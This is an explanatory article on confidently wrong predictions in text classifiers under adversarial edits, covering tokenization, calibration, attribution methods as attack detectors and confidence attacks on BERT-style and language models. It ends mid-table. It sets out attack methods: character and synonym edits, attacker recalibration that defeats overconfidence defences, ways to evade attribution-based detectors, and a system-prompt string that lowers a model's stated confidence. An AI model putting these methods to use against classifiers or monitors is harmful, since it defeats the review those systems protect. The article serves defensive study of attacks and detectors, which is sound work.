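# Detecting confidently wrong predictions under adversarial text manipulation

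## Text classifiers, adversarial texts and attribution scores

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers also return a probability for the category they pick, and other software often acts on it, for example by publishing a comment automatically when the probability is high and sending it to a moderator when it is low. Someone who wants a different outcome can misspell, swap or rephrase words so that the classifier picks the wrong category, though a human reader would still pick the right one. For some of these errors, the classifier returns a probability close to 1, so a system that sends only low-probability cases to a person will not send these for review.

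One proposed remedy is to use explanation methods, several of which score each word of a text for its contribution to the prediction. If manipulation changed these scores in a recognizable way, the change could serve as a warning even when the classifier assigns a high probability to a wrong prediction.

### From words to probabilities

Most experiments on this question use transformers, neural networks that process all the words of a text together, so each word's representation depends on the words around it. The standard example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Google trained it to fill in hidden words across a large body of text, which taught it general patterns of language. Developers then train it further on labelled examples of a specific task.

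BERT reads text as subword tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one. Its vocabulary has 30,522 of them, according to *V2W-BERT* (2021), a study of software vulnerability reports that builds on the model. Common words have their own tokens. The tokenizer splits any other word by taking the longest prefix in the vocabulary, then doing the same with what remains. In one example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), "communicates" splits into "communicate" and "s", which keeps the meaning. In another, "natuee", a typo for "nature", splits into "nat", "ue" and "e", and the combined representation of these pieces is far from that of "nature".

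Each token then becomes a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers that mix in information from the other tokens. BERT places an extra token at the front of every text, and after the last layer the numbers at that position, written *h*, stand for the text as a whole. The final step, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out, multiplies *h* by learned weights and adds constants. This yields one raw score per class, the logit *z*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

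$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the winning class. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. A confidently wrong prediction is a wrong prediction with confidence above a stated threshold, by default 0.9. The softmax always divides a total probability of 1 among the available classes, so the classifier picks one of them even when the text resembles nothing in the training data. The formula does not guarantee that confidence matches the chance that the prediction is right. How well the two agree is called calibration, and it depends on the training and the data.

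The curve from logits to probabilities also flattens towards the top, which matters when explaining a confident prediction because removing important evidence may barely change its probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits seven "decision models", recent classifiers that return probabilities over whatever options the user declares. Their top probability often exceeds 0.95. In one example, a text contains two cues that support the same answer. Removing one cue reduces the evidence from 4.5 to 2.8 on the logit scale, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943.

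### Adversarial text

An adversarial text is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it but a human reader would still give it the original label. A benign text is one that nobody has altered to mislead the classifier, though it may contain accidental typos. The following review serves as an example throughout.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The film was severely awful |
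| Character edit | The film was severely awufl |
| Word substitution | The film was severely terrible |
| Paraphrase | This was a truly dreadful movie |

The original review and the word substitution come from *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), which uses the pair to illustrate a detector. The misspelt and reworded versions are invented. Any reader would call all four reviews negative. If a classifier labels the original negative but labels another version positive with a confidence of 0.97, that version is adversarial for this classifier, and the error is confident. A different classifier might label all four correctly.

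The three altered versions match the three levels at which attacks change text. Character-level attacks insert, delete, swap or substitute characters within words. DeepWordBug, one of the attacks that *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) uses as a test, applies all four operations. Word-level attacks such as TextFooler rank words by their importance to the prediction and replace the most important ones with synonyms until the label changes. Paraphrase attacks reword a whole phrase or sentence. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) produce such texts for *destroR*, a benchmark for Bangla sentiment classifiers, with a paraphrasing model and by translating sentences into English and back.

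The requirement that an attack preserve the text's meaning is hard to meet. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) counts replacement by antonyms among word-level attacks, but an antonym in a film review usually changes the correct label, so a classifier that changes its prediction to match has made no mistake. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a successful attack must fool the model and also satisfy constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and how suspicious the result looks. Which constraints apply depends on the setting. A change that preserves meaning can also change the correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern from early modern English.

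Morris and colleagues then asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether two well-known synonym attacks had kept the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below 4, which stood for "agree". In one case, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When the researchers tightened TextFooler's limits so that its outputs matched human judgment better, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A reported success rate can therefore include both true errors and texts whose correct label has changed, which makes a detector's score on those texts hard to interpret. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tests for this more directly by having people label the altered texts and comparing their answers with the original labels.

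Attackers also differ in what they can see. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) distinguishes three levels of access:

- White-box: the attacker has the model itself, including its weights and gradients.
- Soft-label black-box: the attacker can submit texts and read the probabilities.
- Hard-label black-box: the attacker can submit texts and read only the predicted label.

DeepWordBug and TextFooler need only the classifier's probabilities, which show whether each trial edit makes the wrong answer more likely. An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing until the label changes. Some attacks work with labels alone, but *SEP-Attack* (2026) points out that query-based attacks in general need many queries, which a real service may not allow.

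### How attribution methods score words

An attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each word contributed to a prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define contributions relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. For text, they suggest an all-zero embedding. Other methods represent absence by deleting the word. Most attribution work on text classifiers uses one of the five methods below.

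**Gradient scores** measure how fast the model's output, or its training loss, changes as a word's embedding moves slightly. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions and a word may have several tokens, so many gradients have to be combined into one number. Tuck and Verma take the length of the gradient vector for each token and add up the lengths for a word's tokens. A misspelling that breaks a word into three tokens therefore adds three terms to the sum, which can raise the word's score for reasons that have little to do with the prediction. Gradient scores also miss features wherever the output has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of *f(x)* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets a score of zero although it accounts for the whole rise.

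**Integrated Gradients** repairs this by collecting gradients along the straight line from the baseline *x′* to the actual input *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example just given, with a baseline of 0, the result is 1, which is the full rise. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The method needs a few dozen to a few hundred gradient computations instead of one, and the scores depend on which baseline the user picks.

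**Leave-one-out** removes one word at a time and records the drop in the probability of the predicted class. For the five-word review, this takes six queries, one for the full text and one for each shortened version. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied the idea to sentiment classifiers in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They found that some words, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. However, they computed the scores from the probability of the correct label, which is unavailable when a detector is in use. A detector can only measure each word's support for the label the classifier chose, which may be wrong.

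**LIME** deletes many random subsets of words from a text, records the classifier's output for each altered version, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, limit the explanation to a few words so that a person can understand it.

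**SHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It imagines the words arriving one by one in every possible order and averages the change in output that each word brings. With *N* the set of *M* words and *v(S)* the output when only the words in *S* are present, the score of word *i* is

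$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

A classifier can quickly process all 32 subsets of five words, but thirty words have more than a billion subsets. KernelSHAP, the usual approximation for text, therefore samples subsets and estimates the scores with a weighted regression much like LIME's.

These methods can give quite different scores for the same prediction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.98 on the full review, 0.95 without "severely", 0.90 without "awful" and 0.50 without either. Leave-one-out gives "awful" a score of 0.08 and "severely" 0.03, because the probability stays high as long as one of the two words remains. SHAP, with the remaining three words held fixed, gives them 0.265 and 0.215, which add up to the full rise of 0.48. The scores differ even though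 both calculations are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

How a method removes a word also affects the attribution scores. Deleting "severely" leaves a normal sentence, but deleting "awful" leaves "The film was severely", so part of any change in the output may come from the broken grammar. Delaunay notes that putting a placeholder in the gap preserves the positions of the other words but gives some models a symbol that was absent from their training data. These choices affect any alarm built on attribution scores.

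Three properties of an attribution are easy to confuse:

- Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how well the attribution matches what the model does when words are removed or kept.
- Stability is how little the attribution changes when the text changes slightly without changing its meaning.
- Plausibility is how well the highlighted words match the reasons a person would give.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against treating plausibility as a sign of faithfulness. An explanation of the running example that highlights "awful" looks sensible even if the classifier actually relied on "film".

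### The argument and its four premises

The idea that an explanation can show when to distrust a prediction dates from LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed one prediction to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have no bearing on either subject. A person had to recognise that these words were irrelevant, and no service can have people check the explanation of every prediction. The proposal considered here replaces this human check with a score, such as fidelity or stability, that a program can compute for each text.

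There is some ground for optimism in a neighbouring problem. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes an attacker who plants a rare cue in a classifier's training messages and later adds the cue to arbitrary content. The attack came to succeed 88% of the time while accuracy on ordinary validation data improved, so the usual checks on predictions gave no alarm. The pattern of attributions drifted towards the cue as the attack took hold, with a correlation of 0.79 between drift and attack success. That attacker had corrupted the training data, though, and the drift appeared in the attribution profile of a whole model. Spotting one altered review sent to an intact model is a different task, and the case for doing so needs four premises:

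1. Manipulation changes explanation measures relative to benign text.
2. The change persists among high-confidence predictions.
3. The change is large enough to use at a tolerable false-alarm rate, the false-alarm rate being the share of benign texts that a detector flags.
4. An attacker cannot cheaply remove the change.

If all four hold, a measure of the explanation can indicate that a confident prediction should not be trusted. The argument fails if any one of them is false, and the reason depends on which one.

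Explanations of ordinary predictions are already unstable, so attacked texts need to be compared with benign ones. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) perturbed texts and found that BERT's explanations flipped at a rate of 0.475 across all cases and 0.471 where the predicted label stayed the same. An unstable explanation is therefore evidence of an attack only if explanations are shown to be even less stable for attacked texts. Tuck and Verma compared the two kinds of text and found that hiding an important word moved the model's internal representation of an adversarial text about 1.9 times as far, on average, as that of a benign one. This movement is related to the stability of an attribution but is not the same quantity.

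High confidence needs a separate premise because the attacks researchers use to build test sets don't guarantee it. Attacks like TextFooler swap words until the classifier errs and then stop, which may leave its confidence barely above one half. A plain confidence threshold would catch such a text without attribution scores. A detector could therefore do well on a test set full of these texts without helping to detect confident errors, which matter most. Probabilities also flatten near 1, so attributions computed from them can shrink for confident predictions, whether or not the text was manipulated.

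A difference between adversarial and benign texts is harder to use for detection when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts are adversarial, a detector that catches 90 of them with a 5% false-alarm rate also flags 495 benign texts, so about 85% of its alarms are false. Accidental typos add to the problem, because a tokenizer splits "awufl" into the same fragments whether an attacker or a hasty reviewer typed it.

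The last premise concerns the adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector and designs the text to pass it too. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* justifies testing against informed attackers by Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when everything about it is public. To pass the detector, an attack may need more queries, work on fewer texts, or damage the meaning more. Keeping the explanation method secret would not make the attack much harder. The word-swap attack of Ahmed and colleagues already uses leave-one-out scores to choose which words to replace, and an attacker who can read probabilities could compute the same scores for each finished candidate and discard any whose scores look odd.

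## Confidence and why it fails to flag adversarial errors

The simplest warning sign of a wrong prediction is low confidence. The classifier already computes its confidence, so a check based on explanations is worth running only if it finds errors that a confidence threshold misses. The number of such errors depends on what confidence measures and how an attacker can manipulate it.

### Calibration and temperature

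In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right. With $\hat p$ for the confidence, $\hat y$ for the predicted class and $y$ for the correct one, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts *n* predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages these differences with weights for the size of the bin:

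$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|I_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(I_b) - \mathrm{conf}(I_b)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with a mean confidence of 0.65, of which 65 are right. The differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.075.

A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help find its errors. One that is right 90% of the time and returns 0.9 for every text has an ECE of zero, but its wrong predictions have the same confidence as its correct ones. Rare failures also have little effect on ECE because it is an average. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are adversarial, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the benign texts but wrong with a confidence of 0.97 on every adversarial one. The ECE is just under 0.01, which most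 developers would consider excellent.

The standard repair for a miscalibrated classifier is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperatures above 1 lower confidence, and those below 1 raise it. Developers choose the temperature that makes the probabilities fit labelled texts kept out of training. With two classes and a logit gap of 4, the confidence is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁴), or 0.98. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, and the confidence falls to 0.88. The label stays the same because the division doesn't change which logit is larger.

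With two classes, temperature scaling also keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence. If *g* is the logit gap, the confidence at temperature *T* is 1/(1 + *e*^(−|*g*|/*T*)), which rises with |*g*| at any temperature. A wrong prediction with a gap of 4 therefore has higher confidence than a right one with a gap of 3, whatever *T* is. A service that rescales with a temperature of 2 and sends every text scoring below 0.9 to a moderator would send the same texts if it used the raw scores with a threshold of 0.988. Rescaling can help a developer choose a threshold, but it cannot separate right from wrong predictions any better than the raw scores do.

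With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two texts has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 1, logits of (2, 0, −10) give a confidence of 0.88 and logits of (2.5, 0, 0) give 0.86, but at a temperature of 0.5 the figures become 0.982 and 0.987. The order changes because the remaining probability is spread differently over the losing classes. The same temperature applies to every text, so there is little reason to expect such changes to pick out the adversarial ones.

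### Why training widens the logit gap

Classifiers such as BERT usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With two classes, and *g* now standing for the lead of the correct class over the other, the loss and its slope are

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-g}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dg} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}.$$

The slope is negative for every value of *g*, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, even on a text that the classifier already labels correctly. The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8. Once the classifier labels every training text correctly, doubling all the weights and constants in its final layer doubles every gap and lowers the loss without changing any labels, so no finite set of weights minimizes the loss. In practice, the gaps stay finite because developers stop training at some point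 and often add a penalty on large weights.

This calculation uses only the training texts. On other texts, the classifier has the same large weights but makes more mistakes, so it tends to be overconfident even without an attack. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a successor of BERT, on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. On unaltered test reviews, its accuracy was 89% and its mean confidence was 97%.

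### Small edits and large logit gaps

An adversarial text differs only slightly from a text that the classifier labels correctly. It is tempting to conclude that it must lie close to the decision boundary, where the two logits are equal, and must therefore get a confidence near 0.5. The conclusion doesn't follow, because confidence depends only on the logit gap, while the distance to the boundary also depends on how steeply the gap changes as the input moves. For small movements of the word embeddings, a first-order estimate is

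$$\text{distance to the boundary} \approx \frac{|g|}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert}.$$

A gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 whether the slope is 2, which puts the boundary 2 units away, or 40, which puts it 0.1 units away. Temperature scaling divides the gap and the slope by the same number, so it changes the confidence but not the distance to the boundary.

Text makes the problem worse because it is discrete. Swapping two letters to turn "awful" into "awufl" changes the subword tokens all at once. In an invented example, the logit gap in favour of "negative" is 4 for "The film was severely awful" and −3.5 for the misspelt version. That single swap moves the review well past the decision boundary, and the classifier now returns "positive" with a confidence of 0.97. An attacker who stops at the first change of label therefore gets a confidently wrong prediction with no extra effort.

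### How confident adversarial errors are

Researchers commonly build test sets by running published attacks against the classifier under study, often with the default settings of TextAttack, a software library of such attacks. These attacks stop searching once the label changes, so they don't select for errors with high confidence.

Raina and colleagues measured how confident their film-review classifier was when attacked with PWWS, which replaces influential words with synonyms. Its mean confidence was 86% on the adversarial texts, against 97% on the originals. The 86% may cover every test review, including those on which the attack failed, but the classifier would still have been fairly confident in the errors the attack caused. It labelled 20.4% of the reviews correctly under attack and had mislabelled another 11.0% before the attack. Even if its confidence was 100% on all of these reviews,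 it would average about 80% on the successful attacks.

Errors from attacks that stop early lie further past the decision boundary, on average, than the stopping rule alone would suggest. Confidence is lower on attacked reviews than on untouched ones, so a threshold would catch some of the attacked reviews, but how many can't be determined from the average alone. With two classes, a mean confidence of 86% could mean that no errors are above 90% or that nearly nine in ten are.

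The other common source of test texts is fixed collections such as AdvGLUE, which contains adversarial versions of texts from standard language tasks. Anyone can test a new model on AdvGLUE, but its texts don't come from a search that stopped at that model's decision boundary, so the model's errors may lie anywhere from just past the boundary to far beyond it. Neither source guarantees errors with confidence above 0.9.

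An attacker who wants a confident error can keep editing after the label changes. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can keep each edit that raises the probability of the wrong class. This takes more queries and usually more altered words, so the resulting text is more likely to look odd or change its meaning. How well a confidence threshold protects against such attacks depends heavily on how many more queries and edits they need, but the most detailed measurements of attacks aimed at confidence come from image classifiers.

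### Attacks on confidence that leave the label alone

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies attacks that change a classifier's confidence but not its predicted label. The black-box version makes a small change to an image, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if the confidence moves in the desired direction and the label stays the same. The paper tests four forms of this attack. The first lowers confidence, and the second raises it. The third, called "maximum miscalibration", raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in right ones. The fourth, a random attack, moves the confidence for each image to an arbitrary level.

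The results below are for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The classifier's accuracy was 88.1% throughout.

| Attack | Mean confidence | ECE | Mean queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | – |
| Lower confidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 74 |
| Raise confidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 16 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 73 |
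| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 69 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) in this table understates how serious the attack that raises confidence is. When every prediction has a confidence near 1, the ECE is close to the share of errors, which was 12%. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept almost all of those errors.

Maximum miscalibration is the most damaging form of attack for a system that uses confidence to choose what a person reviews. Ideally for the attacker, every wrong prediction has a confidence of 1 and every right one has the lowest confidence a winning class can have, which is 1/*K* with *K* classes. If *q* is the accuracy, the ECE is then *q*(1 − 1/*K*) + (1 − *q*), which simplifies to 1 − *q*/*K*, or 0.99 in this experiment. The attack reached an ECE of 0.606 within its query limit. Recalibrating with a single temperature is a poor remedy because the attack aims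 to give wrong predictions higher confidence than right ones, and with two classes no temperature could reverse that order.

Raising confidence is harder than lowering it from the same starting point. For images with a confidence of about 0.9, Obadinma and colleagues needed 8.5 queries on average to lower it by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by about the same amount. The shape of the softmax explains at least part of this difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 requires changing the logit gap by 0.8, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 requires changing the gap by 2.4.

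Three existing detectors were also worse at catching these attacks than ordinary ones. Each detector's score is its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random attacked image above a random clean one, with 0.5 being chance. On CIFAR-100, the detectors scored 0.90, 0.998 and 1.00 against the ordinary version of the attack, but only 0.64, 0.78 and 0.52 against the version that raises confidence.

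Obadinma and colleagues compared heat maps from GradCAM, a method that marks the image regions most responsible for a prediction, before and after attacks that moved confidence by at least ten points. The maps barely changed, and they changed least when the attack raised confidence. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only a few chosen images and includes no score. It still suggests that an attacker may be able to make a prediction look more certain without changing its explanation much, in which case a detector that looks for changed explanations would find little.

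An attacker has less freedom with text than with images. An image attack can change many pixels by amounts too small to see, whereas a text attack has to choose from a limited number of spellings and synonyms, many of which a reader would notice. The query counts and success rates above therefore do not apply to text classifiers, but the method can still be used on them because it needs only a way to propose edits and the classifier's probability after each one.

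### Robustness that disappears after recalibration

Extreme confidence can also mislead people who test defences. If a classifier returns 0.9999 for nearly every text, the probability barely changes between trial edits. Attacks such as TextFooler and DeepWordBug use those changes to choose their edits, so they can fail even where a successful edit exists, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

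Raina and colleagues demonstrated this by applying a very low temperature to their ordinary film-review classifier, which raised its mean confidence on clean reviews to 99.98%. This changed no labels, so any text that fooled the original classifier would also fool the modified one. Yet accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

Some training methods make classifiers overconfident by accident. One is DDi, a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to be as misleading as possible. DDi had shown promise on images, but on text it produced a classifier with a mean confidence of 99.97%. The researchers traced this to a step that normalizes gradients. Adding that step to other training methods made those classifiers overconfident too.

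An attacker can undo the effect with temperature scaling, the same method developers use for calibration. The attacker fits a temperature on some labelled texts, runs the attack against the rescaled outputs, and submits the resulting texts to the unmodified classifier. The table gives the accuracy remaining under four attacks, in percent. BAE, which was not used in the other experiments above, replaces words with suggestions from a BERT model.

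| Classifier | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary, made overconfident | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| The same, after the attacker recalibrates | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| DDi training | 39.2 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| DDi training, after the attacker recalibrates | 31.8 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

Recalibration removed nearly all of DDi's apparent gain, leaving an advantage of at most about three percentage points. To recalibrate, the attacker needs the logits, or probabilities with enough decimal places, since their logarithms equal the logits up to a constant that cancels out. A service that rounds 0.9998 and 0.9995 to 1.00 would prevent this. The attacker could still find adversarial texts on another model and try them on the target. When Raina and colleagues did this with texts that fooled the ordinary classifier,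 DDi's accuracy fell, though by less than after recalibration.

The experiment also shows a problem with using a fixed confidence threshold to define confidently wrong predictions. The ordinary classifier and its overconfident copy give the same label to any text, but on texts altered by PWWS their mean confidence was 86% and 99.95%, respectively. The same error can therefore count as confident at a threshold of 0.9 for one classifier but not the other, because the developer chose a different temperature. Comparing two classifiers on their "confident errors" means little unless both are calibrated first.

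Raina and colleagues then looked for a version of the effect that an attacker could not undo. They divided the logits by 200 during training and removed the division afterwards. The division makes a given gap between logits lower the loss far less than usual, so training pushes the logits further apart. After recalibration, this classifier kept 26.8% accuracy under TextFooler and 35.2% under DeepWordBug, compared with 18.8% and 21.1% for a classifier that differed only in its training temperature. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by one point, and TextFooler still left nearly three quarters of the reviews with the wrong label. Since the gain remains after recalibration, flat probabilities cannot explain it. In terms of the distance formula, the logit gaps seem to have grown faster than the slopes, though the researchers left a rigorous explanation to future work.

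They recommended that every robustness test of a text classifier include temperature scaling by the attacker. They tested transformers that return class probabilities and left generative language models to later work. A user can also ask a generative model how confident it is, which gives another kind of confidence to examine.

### Confidence that language models state in words

A language model can state a confidence, such as "80%", along with its answer. The model generates this number as text rather than computing it with a softmax over the possible answers, so it need not match the model's internal probabilities. People use stated confidence because many commercial models do not expose those probabilities.

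In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) first tested how ordinary adversarial texts affect stated confidence by comparing film-review sentences with their altered versions in AdvGLUE. The altered versions reduced accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. This is the study's most important result for catching adversarial errors, since stated confidence barely changes when the answers get worse.

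They then designed attacks aimed at the number itself. One is a variant of TextFooler that ranks words by how far the stated confidence falls without them. Another makes random synonym substitutions, swaps neighbouring words or deletes words, and keeps what works. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from each of three sets, with four ways of asking for confidence:

- asking for an answer and a percentage directly
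- asking the model to reason first
- asking for a confidence at each step of the reasoning
- sampling several answers and averaging their confidence

Across these settings, the TextFooler variant lowered mean stated confidence by 5.8 percentage points and changed 22% of the originally correct answers. The random word-edit attack lowered it by 7.6 points and changed 42%. Some of those answer changes may be reasonable, because deleting or moving a word can alter the question's meaning.

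Attacks sometimes changed many answers while barely affecting stated confidence. When GPT-3.5 answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, an attack with typos changed a third of the answers that had been right, but mean stated confidence only fell from 94.4% to 93.4%. In a separate test, Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions in order of importance. Answers changed increasingly often, yet mean stated confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even with most of the question gone. Adding a phrase that told the model to alter its confidence produced very large shifts, so stated confidence seems to respond more readily to instructions about tone than to the evidence in the question.

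The largest reductions in confidence came from a string of words attached to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. A search procedure assembled the string from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. It lowered the mean confidence of Llama-3-8B by at most 29.5 points, compared with 1.3 points for random words from the same list. Someone who only submits a film review has no access to the system prompt, so this threat concerns compromised software more than manipulated texts. Defences that paraphrase or perturb the prompt helped little and often also changed the confidence on harmless prompts.

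All of these attacks lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise it, reasoning that models already state such high confidence that it has little room to rise. An attacker who wants a confidently wrong answer may therefore not need a special attack. Obadinma and Zhu got similar results when they repeated two of the attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, but all four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

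### Confidence and calibration in recent decision models

The decision models that Delaunay audited in November 2026 return real class probabilities, which avoids the problem of generated numbers. They also return a separate field called "confidence", and a developer could easily take it for an independent estimate of reliability. Delaunay worked out how Ollama, the software that ran the models, computes it. In the version used for the audit, with *K* options and a top probability of max *p*, all seven models returned exactly

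$$c = \frac{\max p - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

The confidence formula rescales the top probability so that an even split gives 0 and certainty gives 1. With two options, a probability of 0.95 becomes a confidence of 0.90. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the predictions, so confidence is no more useful than the top probability for deciding which ones to withhold. An earlier version of Ollama used a different formula, based on how evenly the probability is spread over the options. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old formula gives 0.632 and the new one gives 0.844. A service that withholds predictions with confidence below 0.8 would have withheld this one before the software update and returned it afterwards, even though the model hadn't changed.

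The confidence field becomes misleading when a developer merges options afterwards. Delaunay encountered this problem with HANS, a test of whether a model can tell when one sentence implies another. HANS has two answers, "entailment" and "non-entailment", but the audited models chose among three options, two of which count as non-entailment. If a model gives entailment a probability of 0.40 and the other two options 0.30 each, the merged probability of non-entailment is 0.60, but the confidence field is 0.10 because the software computes it before the merger. For all seven models, the field was worse than the merged probability at ranking right predictions above wrong ones on HANS.

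HANS also shows how confident errors arise without an attacker. Its sentences exploit syntactic shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies every clause it contains. For example, "If the shop closed, the manager went home" contains "the shop closed" but does not imply it. The two smallest models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, relied on this shortcut and were right on only 16% and 21% of the items where a contained clause was not implied. Their overall accuracy on HANS was 74% and 68%, with an ECE of 0.18 and 0.19. One of them, Laya-421M, was the most accurate model on an ordinary test of the same task, with 96% accuracy and an ECE of 0.05. The five larger models largely avoided the shortcut, with accuracy on HANS between 89% and 94% and an ECE between 0.025 and 0.087.

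The HANS sentences were designed to be hard, but no one altered them to change a model's answer, so they count as benign texts here. A detector of manipulation should not flag them, while a system that withholds untrustworthy predictions should flag many of them. A measure that works well for one purpose may therefore do badly for the other.

Temperature scaling removed much of the miscalibration. For Tev1-0.8B, the other small model, it reduced the ECE on HANS from 0.189 to 0.037. The model's probabilities then gave a fair idea of how often it would err, but the scaling corrected none of its errors, and it still got about a third of the items wrong.

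A vague question had a similar effect on the larger models. Delaunay gave them notes on emergency patients and asked, "Does the patient require immediate care?" The correct answer was yes only for patients who needed resuscitation. Tev1-4B also answered yes for every patient with an urgent but stable condition, so its accuracy was 67% and its ECE was 0.269. When Delaunay specified in the question that urgent cases did not count, accuracy rose to 89% and the ECE fell to 0.070. Some confident errors thus occur without an attack or a defect in the softmax, because the wording describes a different category from the one the developer had in mind.

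Delaunay also tested the models with typos, altering 5%, 10% or 20% of the longer content words at random. At 20%, accuracy fell by 3 to 11 percentage points across the six decision models compared, and between 6% and 16% of the labels changed. The detailed calibration results are for Tev1-0.8B, with 150 texts per task:

| Task, with 20% typos | Change in accuracy | Labels changed | Change in ECE (95% interval) |
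|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs | −12 points | 17% | +0.049 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| HANS | −16 points | 28% | +0.059 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Emergency notes | −1 point | 3% | −0.001 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

On the sentence pairs and HANS, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by much less than accuracy fell, which suggests that the model's confidence also dropped, though by less than its accuracy. The intervals are wide enough that the true change in calibration could be close to zero. Performance on the emergency notes hardly dropped, because the notes usually contain several signs of the same condition and a typo in one leaves the others readable.

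These typos affected random words but never negations such as "not" and "never", whereas an attacker would target the words that matter most.

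## How character edits cause confident errors

One misspelling in the right place can turn a correct prediction into a confident error, because the classifier processes "awufl" as a different sequence of tokens from "awful", not as a misspelling of it.

### One misspelling, step by step

The table shows how a BERT-style tokenizer might split "awful" and its misspelling. Two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

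| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| awful | awful |
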